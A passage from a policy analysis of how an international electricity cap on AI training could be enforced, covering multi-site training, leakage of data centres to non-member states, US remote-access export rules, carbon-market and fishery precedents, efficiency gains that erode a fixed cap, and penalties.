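The agreement would also have to define who counts as the owner. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that lets customers use two data centres 83 km apart as a single cluster. QTS owns the buildings, while WhiteFibre runs the service over another company's optical fibre. The owner would differ depending on whether the agreement counted whoever owned the buildings or whoever owned the chips.

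Under a customer rule, the authority can detect the whole 130 MW if all five cloud companies report to it and identify the developer in the same way. The authority would have to treat subsidiaries and other companies under common control as one customer, as tax authorities often do. It should also add up each customer's megawatt-hours over a year, not just megawatts at any moment, or a developer could evade the limit by renting from the five companies one after another. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

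This rule would wrongly cover a company that rented 130 MW just to answer its users' questions, and it would miss a project like Covenant-72B, in which many participants each contribute a little and none is the main customer. Closing this gap is not urgent while such projects remain so small.

Adding up electricity use by training run comes closest to what the agreement is meant to limit, and would cover both the developer and the volunteers. But someone has to know that the chips at five sites are training the same model. The number of sites may also change during the run, so a list of them could be out of date within a week. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested adding and removing groups of chips during training, and the model's quality did not suffer.

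The customer and training-run rules would probably work best together. Any customer whose total across all suppliers exceeded the threshold would have to declare what each block of chips was doing. The verifier could check some of those declarations by rerunning the work, and apply the limit to each model. Sites below the threshold would still have to report their customers, because otherwise nobody could calculate each customer's total.

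### Why electricity records cannot link the sites

The utility's customer at each of the five sites is the cloud company, or perhaps the building's owner, so the developer's name does not appear on any of the electricity bills. A meter on the feed to the rented racks would separate the developer's 26 MW from the other customers' 34 MW, but the verifier would still need the cloud company's records to know who was renting those racks.

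With a fast meter, the verifier might recognise the rhythm of training at all five sites and conclude that each was training something. But five developers training separate models of the same kind, on 20,000 chips each, could produce the same five records as one developer training a single model across the sites. The separate runs might be legal, since each would be well below 100 MW, while the single run would break the rule. Better meters could not distinguish the two cases, because a power reading contains no information about where the results go.

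The timing of changes in power use could sometimes suggest that sites are training a model together. Covenant-72B's participants all stopped computing at about the same time, roughly every 21 minutes, to exchange results, so their power use may well have dipped together. Other systems have no common pause. In the one that Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe, the chips keep computing during exchanges and each group works at its own speed, mainly so that a fault in one place does not stop the rest. Unrelated sites can also change their load together, for instance when electricity prices change. Matching power records would therefore be a reason to investigate but not proof of joint training, and records that do not match would not rule it out.

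Most of the evidence linking the sites is commercial. The developer has a contract with each cloud company and pays it every month, and the sites have to exchange results over a network. Renting from five companies creates five sets of records outside the developer's control, and all five companies would have to falsify their accounts to hide the total. A developer that owned 13 small sites would leave fewer independent records, though a registry of AI chips could show that the same buyer had equipped them all.

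Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat finding large, scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking the work done at known data centres. For this task they rely mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, supplemented by satellite images. They warn that it is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A run at 13 sites would probably need more staff than a run at one, but many of them could work at a rented site without knowing what its customer was training.

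## Moving data centres abroad

The developer in the last example rented 130 MW from five cloud companies, and it could have chosen five in another country. If that country has not joined the agreement, no member's meters record the electricity, and the run does not count towards the limit, even if the developer's staff stay where they are. The sixth premise is that developers cannot do this, or that the agreement can still cover the training when they do.

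Economists call such movement leakage. In climate policy, they measure it as the rise in emissions outside the regulated area divided by the fall inside it. If a carbon price cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes and raises them abroad by 15 tonnes, the leakage rate is 15%. A developer that switches off a 130 MW site and does the same work at an identical one abroad causes 100% leakage.

### Where the large sites are, and why they move

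Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) put China's share at about 15%, although its dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity. On those figures, an agreement between the two countries would have covered about nine-tenths of advanced AI computing.

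That share could fall quickly. In May 2025 the US government announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that includes a planned 5 GW data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan, 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Running at full power all year, the campus would use about 44 TWh, or 9% of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

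Developers build data centres in the Gulf mainly for power, permits and money. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that Gulf states can build power stations quickly, have lighter permitting rules and are eager to invest their oil revenues. The Carnegie Endowment says US projects still move faster than those in most other countries, but that grid capacity, permits and political support increasingly limit them. Security is one reason to build at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

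Chinese developers have a different reason to go abroad, because US export controls restrict the sale of the best chips to them. *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a blog post by the data centre contractor Introl, says that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent contracted for 15,000 through a Japanese provider. At the GB200 speed given earlier, 15,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 74 days. The export controls have therefore already caused a kind of leakage in AI computing.

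### Place, owner and customer

An agreement could assign electricity to the state where the machines use it, the home state of the company that owns the machines, or the home state of the customer that orders the work. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 20,000 H100s from a Malaysian company in Malaysia, and a US developer builds and owns a 130 MW site in the UAE.

| What decides the responsible state | Chinese developer in Malaysia | US developer in the UAE |
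|---|---|---|
| Where the machines use the electricity | Malaysia | UAE |
| Who owns the machines | Malaysia | United States |
| Who orders the work | China | United States |

If China and the United States have joined the agreement but Malaysia and the UAE have not, counting electricity use by the data centre's location misses both projects. Counting by the owner's country covers only the project in the UAE, and counting by the customer's country covers both.

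Counting electricity use by the country where the data centre is located is still the simplest rule between members, because everyone knows which country a building is in and the host government can let inspectors enter.

Ownership is harder to establish. When OpenAI announced the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, it said that the Emirati company G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, so who counted as the owner might depend on whether the agreement's test was based on the building, the chips or the operator. A company may also have owners in several countries. US chip rules are often based on the country of a company's ultimate parent, and SemiAnalysis (2025), a research firm, points out that under that test the Swedish carmaker Volvo counts as Chinese, because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

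Counting electricity by customer has the widest reach but gives up direct metering. China could order its developer to declare the 20,000 chips it rents in Malaysia, but it could not send inspectors to read the meter there without Malaysia's consent, so it would have to estimate the electricity from invoices. At 1.3 kW per chip, 20,000 H100s draw 26 MW and would use 91 GWh over the 146 days needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate depends on honest invoices and on the conversion from chip-hours to energy, so the state would in effect be limiting rented computation.

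The agreement could combine these rules, counting electricity by location within member states and by customer or owner when a member's company uses machines in a non-member state. This would avoid counting the same megawatt-hour twice, but it would not cover a non-member state's developers working in that state.

### The US rule on remote access

The United States began to regulate rented chips according to who the customer is on 19 November 2026. Until then, its rules mostly depended on the chips' destination and owner. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

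In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US export control agency, issued guidance confirming that this requirement also applies to subsidiaries outside China, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains. This had been unclear after the government stopped enforcing another set of chip rules. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Blackwell chips without a licence.

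Renting chips remained legal. The agency had decided in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer needed a licence to buy 20,000 H100s for its Malaysian subsidiary, but not to rent them from a neighbouring data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a path of least resistance around the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the agency explicit power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

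The agency instead used its existing power over the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the restricted countries. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

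The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840 (990 × 16), so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. These use about 1 MW, roughly a tenth of the power used by the smallest site that satellite searches reliably find. The agency can set the threshold this low because it relies on the records of chip sellers and cloud companies, which have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

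Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unit. That would cover a cloud company that splits one customer's work across several of its own sites. It is less clear how the rule would treat a developer that rents 700 H100s from each of 30 unrelated companies and connects them with its own software. The sites might count as linked, but each company could honestly say that it did not know about the link.

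The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Shipments are exempt if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A US developer could therefore move its training to Malaysia. Shipments to the UAE and Saudi Arabia do need a licence, but the US government supports the Abu Dhabi campus. An international limit would have to apply to a government's own companies abroad as well as to its rivals' companies.

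The rule is too new to show whether regulation by customer works, and it depends on US control over the chips, which a group of other states would not have. It also measures chip performance instead of electricity, so the agency does not need a meter in Malaysia.

### Carbon leakage

Europe has had a place-based limit on carbon dioxide since 2005, and for years many economists expected it to drive factories abroad, mostly based on computer models of the world economy. Branger and Quirion pooled 25 studies in their 2014 paper, *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* Typical estimates of leakage from carbon pricing in rich countries ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%.

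Studies of what actually happened found much less. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2019), Naegele and Zaklan tested whether Europe had begun to import more from the industries with the highest emission costs, as it should have if the EU market had pushed production abroad. They compared trade flows from 2004, before the market opened, with those from 2007 and 2011, both by value and by the carbon dioxide released in making the goods. They found no evidence of leakage.

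Multinationals should find it easiest to move production, because they already have factories in several regions. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (2022), Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for such shifts within companies, using the regional emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported between 2007 and 2014. The EU carbon market covered 261 of them. Compared with the others, those 261 did not shift emissions out of Europe, even to countries with lax climate policies.

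The forecasts and the later studies measure slightly different things. The forecasting models also include the extra fuel other countries burn when lower European demand reduces world prices, an effect that the later studies cannot detect because they compare companies or industries. But the later studies are better evidence on whether regulated factories move away.

The factories stayed partly because carbon was cheap, at less than €10 a tonne for much of 2012 to 2014, and partly because the EU gave many of them most of their allowances free. Suppose a steelworks emits 100,000 tonnes, receives 80,000 free allowances and can buy more at €20 each. It pays €400,000 instead of €2 million, and it loses the free allowances if it moves abroad. Martin and colleagues interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six countries for *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, published in 2014,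 and concluded that the EU could have achieved the same reduction in relocation risk with far fewer free allowances. Even so, the studies of leakage cannot show what would have happened with a high carbon price and no free allowances.

A strict electricity limit would give AI companies a much stronger reason to move. Cleanview estimates that AI data centres earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so a company that had to shut down 130 MW would lose about $1.3–1.6 billion in annual revenue. The loss would be more than $1,100 per megawatt-hour, well over ten times a typical wholesale electricity price. Free allowances would not help much, because a developer whose planned training run exceeds a fixed budget cannot do the run, whereas a steelworks that receives them can buy more and produce as much steel as before.

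### The EU's border charge

The EU is replacing free allowances for some industries with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers of goods such as steel, aluminium and cement must account for the emissions from making them, starting with goods imported in 2026. They can buy the first certificates in February 2027, at a price based on the EU carbon market, and must submit their first declarations by the end of September 2027. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

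The charge starts very small because European producers still get most of their free allowances. Suppose an importer brings in steel whose production released 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, exactly the amount the EU's benchmark allows. If the steel is imported in 2026, the importer needs certificates for only 2.5% of that, or 50 tonnes. The share rises each year until 2034, when the importer would need certificates for all 2,000 tonnes. It will therefore be several years before anyone can say how well the charge prevents leakage.

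A trained model is a file, so it can enter a country without passing through customs, where officials can weigh a shipment of steel and ask for its papers. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in under 15 minutes. The model can also stay abroad, because users can send their questions to the foreign data centre and receive only text in return.

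States could instead apply the charge, or a ban, to sales of access to models, and require sellers to prove how much electricity went into training them. A developer that wanted customers in Europe and the United States would have a good reason to comply, but the proof would have to come from a meter abroad. The EU assigns default emissions values to imports without verified data, and an agreement could similarly assign a high default figure for electricity use to any model without proof. None of this would affect a government that trained a model for its own intelligence services and never sold access.

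### Flags of convenience and port checks

The owner of a fishing boat can escape a fishery agreement and keep fishing in the same part of the high seas by registering the boat in a state that has not joined the agreement or does not enforce it. Such a registration is called a flag of convenience. It works because a boat on the high seas is mainly under the control of the state where it is registered, whose flag it flies, and the agreement binds only the states that join it.

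In *Tracking Elusive and Shifting Identities of the Global Fishing Fleet* (2023), Park and colleagues matched the identities of about 35,000 vessels with ten years of position data, which let them follow a boat when it changed its name or flag. Boats that were potentially unauthorised or outside international regulation did about 17% of the fishing on the high seas. Reflagging took place in just a few ports, mainly among fleets with a high share of foreign owners.

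Some governments respond by regulating owners. Spain, for example, has fined Spanish companies over foreign-flagged boats that fished illegally in the Southern Ocean. This requires investigators to find the real owner behind a chain of companies, and they would have to do the same for an AI developer that set up a subsidiary in a non-member state.

The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, avoids the question of ownership. It relies on boats eventually having to land their catch and refuel. Before entering a member's port, a foreign boat must ask permission and give details of its identity, licences and catch. The port state can refuse entry, or let the boat in only for an inspection. If inspectors find good evidence of illegal fishing, the boat may not land its fish or take on fuel, and the port state informs the flag state. More than 80 parties have joined, counting the EU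 as one. A skipper can still look for a port in a non-member state or transfer the catch to another ship at sea, so the checks work better when they cover more ports.

### Which precedent fits data centres

Data centres, like steelworks, cannot easily be moved, so the European evidence gives some reason to think that existing ones would stay where they are. The comparison is much weaker for new data centres, because steelworks last for decades and few companies had to decide where to build during the period the studies covered. The capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months, which is more than a tenfold increase in two years. If that continues, most of the computing power that matters to an agreement will soon be in data centres whose locations developers have not yet chosen.

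Renting is more like reflagging a ship, since a developer can sign a contract and have its work running abroad the same week. The case of Chinese developers suggests that developers readily do this when they would otherwise go without the best chips. An agreement that counted electricity only by where it was used would therefore probably fail first through rented capacity, and its members would need the customer rule from the start.

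Low average leakage would matter more here than in a carbon market, as would a small reporting error. If members cut their AI electricity use by 10 TWh and 5% of that reappeared elsewhere, that 500 GWh would be enough for five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s.

Chip deliveries are the closest equivalent to a port check. Chips come from a few suppliers and have to physically cross a border, so members that control the supply could refuse to sell to data centres without a verifier's meters. Trackers could help show whether the chips stay where the buyer said they would, and the New Lines Institute proposes making trackers a formal part of the arrangement with the UAE. Construction also gives some warning, because a campus of several gigawatts usually takes years to build and is easy to see from space. However, xAI had all 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 online about three months after it announced the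 site.

Controls on deliveries cannot be used to recover chips already delivered. At GB300 speeds, one year's supply of chips under the UAE deal could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. A limit that excluded the UAE would therefore be much easier to enforce if members agreed on it before those chips were delivered, or made the meters a condition of delivery now.

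## Efficiency gains under a fixed limit

The seventh premise is that a limit keeps its meaning over the years. States could leave a 100 MW cap in force for a decade, but developers would get more out of 100 MW every year. Better chips perform more operations per joule, and better algorithms and data reach the same capability with fewer operations. The two gains multiply:

effective compute = energy used × operations per joule × algorithmic efficiency

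Effective compute is the size of a training run adjusted for how much capability the developer gets from each operation. It depends on the electricity used, the number of operations the hardware performs per unit of electricity, and the capability gained per operation. An electricity meter measures only the electricity used.

### More operations per joule

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, bases this figure on nine widely used chips and gives a confidence interval of 30–60%. A broader set of 47 chips, from 2010 to 2023, improved by 26% a year. The rate varies from chip to chip. Nvidia's B200 was 62% more efficient than the H100 of two years earlier, or 27% a year, while Google's TPU v6 was 67% more efficient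 than its predecessor of just over a year earlier.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training could add to these gains. In theory, it doubles the operations per joule, though the training may work less well. EPRI calculates that a full doubling spread over five years would raise the annual improvement in efficiency from 33% to 52% during that period. Developers could make this switch only once. EPRI doesn't expect chips to reach physical limits on efficiency for at least another decade.

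### Fewer operations for the same capability

The second gain is probably larger but much less certain. Researchers usually measure it by how much less training computation a newer model needs to match an older one. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and developers can match it a year later with 2 × 10²⁵, the gain is a factor of five.

One way to estimate the rate of efficiency gains is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least computation at each date, and fit a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for many levels. Another way is to fit a statistical model to the size, date and test scores of many AI models, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the rate from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Gundlach's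 *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* counts only gains at a fixed model size and with fixed data. The review in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) adds its author's best guess.

| Source | Algorithmic gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | none |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | none |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× |
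| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× |

The title of MIRI's post comes from a weighted average of the same data whose median is 16× a year.

Part of the disagreement comes from having so few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compared individual models directly, a method it calls "quite unreliable", and got anything from 2× to 400×. Developers also tune their models to do well on standard tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

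A second dispute is about what the estimates measure. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Epoch AI thinks much of the gap comes from better data, including text written by larger models. In an early example of distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of the training computation. Part of that saving appears only because the figure excludes the computation used to train BERT. Even if an agreement counted the computation used to produce synthetic data, developers could still use models trained before it took effect to train new ones.

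The third dispute matters most for a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. The components they tested together improved efficiency by less than 10×. They estimated that all innovations together gave small models a gain of less than 100×, or about 1.5× a year, compared with 2.5× a year in the earlier estimate.

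Most of the remaining gains seem to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The main one was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its efficiency advantage over the older LSTM design grew from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who kept scaling up their training runs therefore got more out of the same invention every year, and this was counted as new algorithmic progress. The weak point is that the conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP while the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, as Epoch AI points out.

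### How fast a cap would have to fall

To hold capability constant, the cap has to fall as fast as efficiency rises:

cap after t years = starting cap / (hardware gain × algorithmic gain)ᵗ

Suppose chips improve by a factor of 1.6 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. Each megawatt then supports 4.8 times as much effective training compute every year. To keep effective training compute constant, a 100 MW cap must fall to about 21 MW after one year, 4 MW after two and 0.9 MW after three. After about 18 months, the cap drops below 10 MW, roughly the size of the smallest hidden site that satellite searches reliably find.

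The next table uses a hardware gain of 1.4 and a range of algorithmic gains close to the published estimates.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Cap after 1 year (MW) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Months until it passes 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 45 | 20 | 8.9 | 34 |
| 3× | 24 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 19 |
| 6× | 12 | 1.4 | 0.17 | 13 |
| 10× | 7.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 20× | 3.6 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 8 |

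Even under the lowest estimate, the cap falls below 10 MW within three years. After that, a hidden site could be large enough to break the agreement but too small for a satellite search to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less computation. Inspectors can still monitor each chip at a declared site, and tracking new chips from the factory does not depend on the size of the site they go to.

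*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a 100 MW cap would have to fall to the power draw of one H100 in about eight years to keep restricting the same capabilities. With a tenfold gain each year, it would have to fall that far in just over four years.

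Those dates assume that the gains continue at the same rate and apply equally to small runs. Small-scale results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that progress would slow as the cap forced developers to train with less computation. The rows for 10× and 20× are therefore better guides to the first year than to the third.

### What a fixed cap would still slow

A cap can be useful without holding capability constant. Much of the growth in training has come from using more electricity, and a fixed cap would stop that part. According to EPRI, the computation used in frontier training runs has grown by 4.2 times a year since 2018 and their power demand by 2.2 times. The rest of the growth came from more efficient chips and longer runs. Under a fixed power cap, the computation in the largest runs would still grow by about 1.9 times a year (4.2 divided by 2.2).

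A fixed energy budget for each run would be stricter, because a longer run uses more energy. Only the hardware gain of about 1.4 would remain. The difference between the two limits should narrow, since many runs already last more than 100 days. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that run lengths will grow by 10–20% a year, down from 26–50%.

The table combines these rates with three algorithmic gains. It assumes that capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, so each doubling adds the same amount of capability. The months in brackets show how long it would take to make the progress that would take one year without the limit.

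| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute with no limit | With a fixed power cap | With a fixed energy budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 6.7× | 3.1× (20 months) | 2.2× (28 months) |
| 3× | 12.6× | 5.7× (17 months) | 4.2× (21 months) |
| 10× | 42× | 19× (15 months) | 14× (17 months) |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute is growing by about 10× a year, which is closest to the middle row. It describes this estimate as conservative.

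The slowdown would be greater if algorithmic progress depended on growing computation. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of computation also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. By that rule, a year's progress would take about 27 months under a fixed power cap if the cap also covered experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes historical evidence that researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and test the biggest algorithmic advances.

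But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their training runs kept getting larger. Under a fixed cap, they would have good reason to look for other kinds of algorithms. They would also buy the most efficient chips available and replace old ones sooner, so 1.9 may underestimate the remaining growth.

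A year's progress would plausibly take 15 to 27 months under a fixed power cap. The cap's effect on the size of training runs would grow over time. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to draw 4–16 GW by 2030 if nothing limits them, 40 to 160 times what a 100 MW cap would allow.

### When AI speeds up the research

All these figures come from a period when people did most of the research. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when METR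 includes other developers' models. Outsiders cannot examine much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR measured capability, which also rises with computation, so its figure is not an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. If algorithmic progress did double its pace, from 3× a year to 9×, effective compute would grow 17× a year under a fixed power cap, faster than the 12.6× in the table for no cap. The constant-capability cap would fall below 10 MW after 11 months instead of 19.

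Whether such a speed-up could sustain itself with a fixed stock of chips is the subject of a model by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It has two conditions. AI has to take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough, or people become the bottleneck. It also has to become efficient enough to run, or the fixed chips cannot supply enough automated researchers. For the second condition, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort:

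efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are logarithmic and correspond to growth of about 2.5 and 2.4 times a year. A result above 1 means that efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles, which is enough to keep progress accelerating. The result of 1.07 is so close to 1 that a small error could mean the true value is below it. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs, but Tadepalli says this share is not a probability. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty.

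The model leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, which Epoch AI considers a serious bottleneck. Epoch AI leans against expecting a self-sustaining explosion but does not rule one out. A later report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, adds that the difficulty of dividing and coordinating work among millions of automated researchers could delay such an explosion.

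Tadepalli's model holds fixed the chips that run the AI researchers. This matters for an electricity limit because running AI researchers counts as inference, so a limit on training alone would let developers add as many of these chips as they could buy. A cap on all of a developer's AI electricity would restrict these chips, although they would still become more productive. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), partly because of better hardware and algorithms.

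### Technological creep in fisheries

Fishery scientists call the same problem technological creep, the steady rise in what a fixed amount of a regulated input can produce. A boat with the same engine and days at sea catches more once it has satellite navigation and a better fish finder. Palomares and Pauly (2019), in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power*, combined about 50 estimates and found that fishing power typically rises about 2% a year, which doubles it in 35 years. Studies of short periods tended to give higher rates, presumably because researchers often study a new device just as boats are adopting it. Estimates of algorithmic progress from a few recent models may have the same bias.

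If hardware efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, the effective compute from each megawatt doubles in less than six months. An electricity limit left unchanged for five years would then be about 1,300 times too loose. A limit on fishing effort left unchanged for the same period would be about 10% too loose.

The regulator of the Pacific halibut fishery did keep up with its fleet. Canada and the United States manage the stock through a joint commission, which for decades set a total catch and closed the season when boats had taken it. Because individual boats had no quotas, they raced each other with more gear and larger crews, and the commission had to close the season earlier and earlier. In British Columbia, the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. Off much of Alaska, the season was down to a few openings of about a day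 each by the early 1990s.

The British Columbia season got shorter by about 21% a year. At the efficiency gains just given, an electricity cap would have to fall by 76% a year to hold capability constant. The commission could also reliably tell from the landings when boats had caught the permitted amount. The two countries eventually ended the race by giving boats individual shares of the catch, after which the season lasted about eight months. An AI agreement that kept lowering its cap could start a similar race, since each developer would want to train its largest model before the next reduction.

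### Carbon limits per unit of output

Some carbon markets also fix one factor and let another grow. In its first years, China's national market gave power plants allowances for each megawatt-hour they generated, so total allowances rose with output. If the allowance per megawatt-hour falls by 1% a year while generation grows by 5%, permitted emissions rise by about 4%. Such intensity-based limits encourage efficiency but do not guarantee a reduction in total emissions. In 2025 China said it would begin introducing absolute caps in some industries by 2027.

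A fixed limit in megawatts caps total electricity use, but as a limit on capability it has the same weakness as China's limit, because efficiency can improve while power stays constant. An efficiency standard for AI, such as a maximum number of joules per operation, would be worse, because it would reward developers for buying better chips without limiting how many they ran.

### Keeping the limit up to date

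The simplest remedy is to write the reductions into the agreement. The EU does this with its carbon cap, which currently falls each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline. For AI, the rate would be hard to choose. If negotiators assumed an algorithmic gain of 3× a year and it was actually 10×, after two years the cap would allow 11 times as much effective compute as they intended. If they made the opposite mistake, the cap would be 11 times too strict and would ban a great deal of work they meant to permit.

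States could also aim to slow the growth of effective compute rather than stop it. If hardware efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3 each year, letting effective compute double annually would require lowering a 100 MW cap to 48 MW after one year, 23 MW after two, and 11 MW after three. The 11 MW cap would still be just above the smallest facility size that satellites can detect, so states would have some time to build up chip tracking.

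A technical body could review the rate, as the halibut commission did with its seasons. The hardware part would be fairly easy to review, because inspectors can test each new chip. The algorithmic part depends on methods that developers keep secret, and Anthropic's redactions show how little they may let outsiders publish. The body would therefore need a right to see training methods and results. It would also have to meet often, because even with an algorithmic gain of only 3×, each megawatt does 43% more after three months. It should be able to lower the cap without a new treaty. A sensible default would be for the cap to fall on schedule unless the body voted to delay the reduction, so that a state could not keep the cap high by blocking decisions.

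Restating the limit in FLOP would remove the hardware gain, since a count of operations doesn't depend on the chip. The algorithmic gain would remain, and at 3× a year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵, 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.7 × 10²⁴ over three years to offset it. The electricity limit would also become an estimate, which inspectors would have to recalculate for each new type of chip.

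A limit on capability would need no correction for either gain, but testers can measure a model's capability only once the model exists. The developer may also hide what the model can do, or improve it after the test. Capability tests would be more useful as a trigger for lowering an energy or FLOP limit. If a model trained within the limit scored above an agreed level, the technical body could reduce the limit before other developers trained similar models.

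## Penalties and inspection between states

The last premise is that a company or state that breaks the limit faces consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice. In the simplest model, compliance pays if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose the operator of the 130 MW site secretly uses an extra 91,000 MWh, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on H100s. That electricity would bring in about $100 million in revenue, based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centres earn. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter this. A government that expects the model to give it a military lead would value the gain far more highly, and perhaps no fine would be large enough.

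### From a meter reading to a penalty

Four things have to happen before anyone pays. Suppose a site has a 100 MW cap and its meter reads 130 MW.

| Step | Question to settle | What the meter contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did the site exceed its limit? | nearly the whole answer |
| Attribution | Which company and which state are responsible? | the site's location, but not the customer's name |
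| Judgement | Was it a breach, or a fault or permitted exception? | the size and length of the excess |
| Penalty | What should it cost? | the number of megawatt-hours to charge for |

The meter contributes much less if the limit is an energy budget for a single run, because it records only the site's total.

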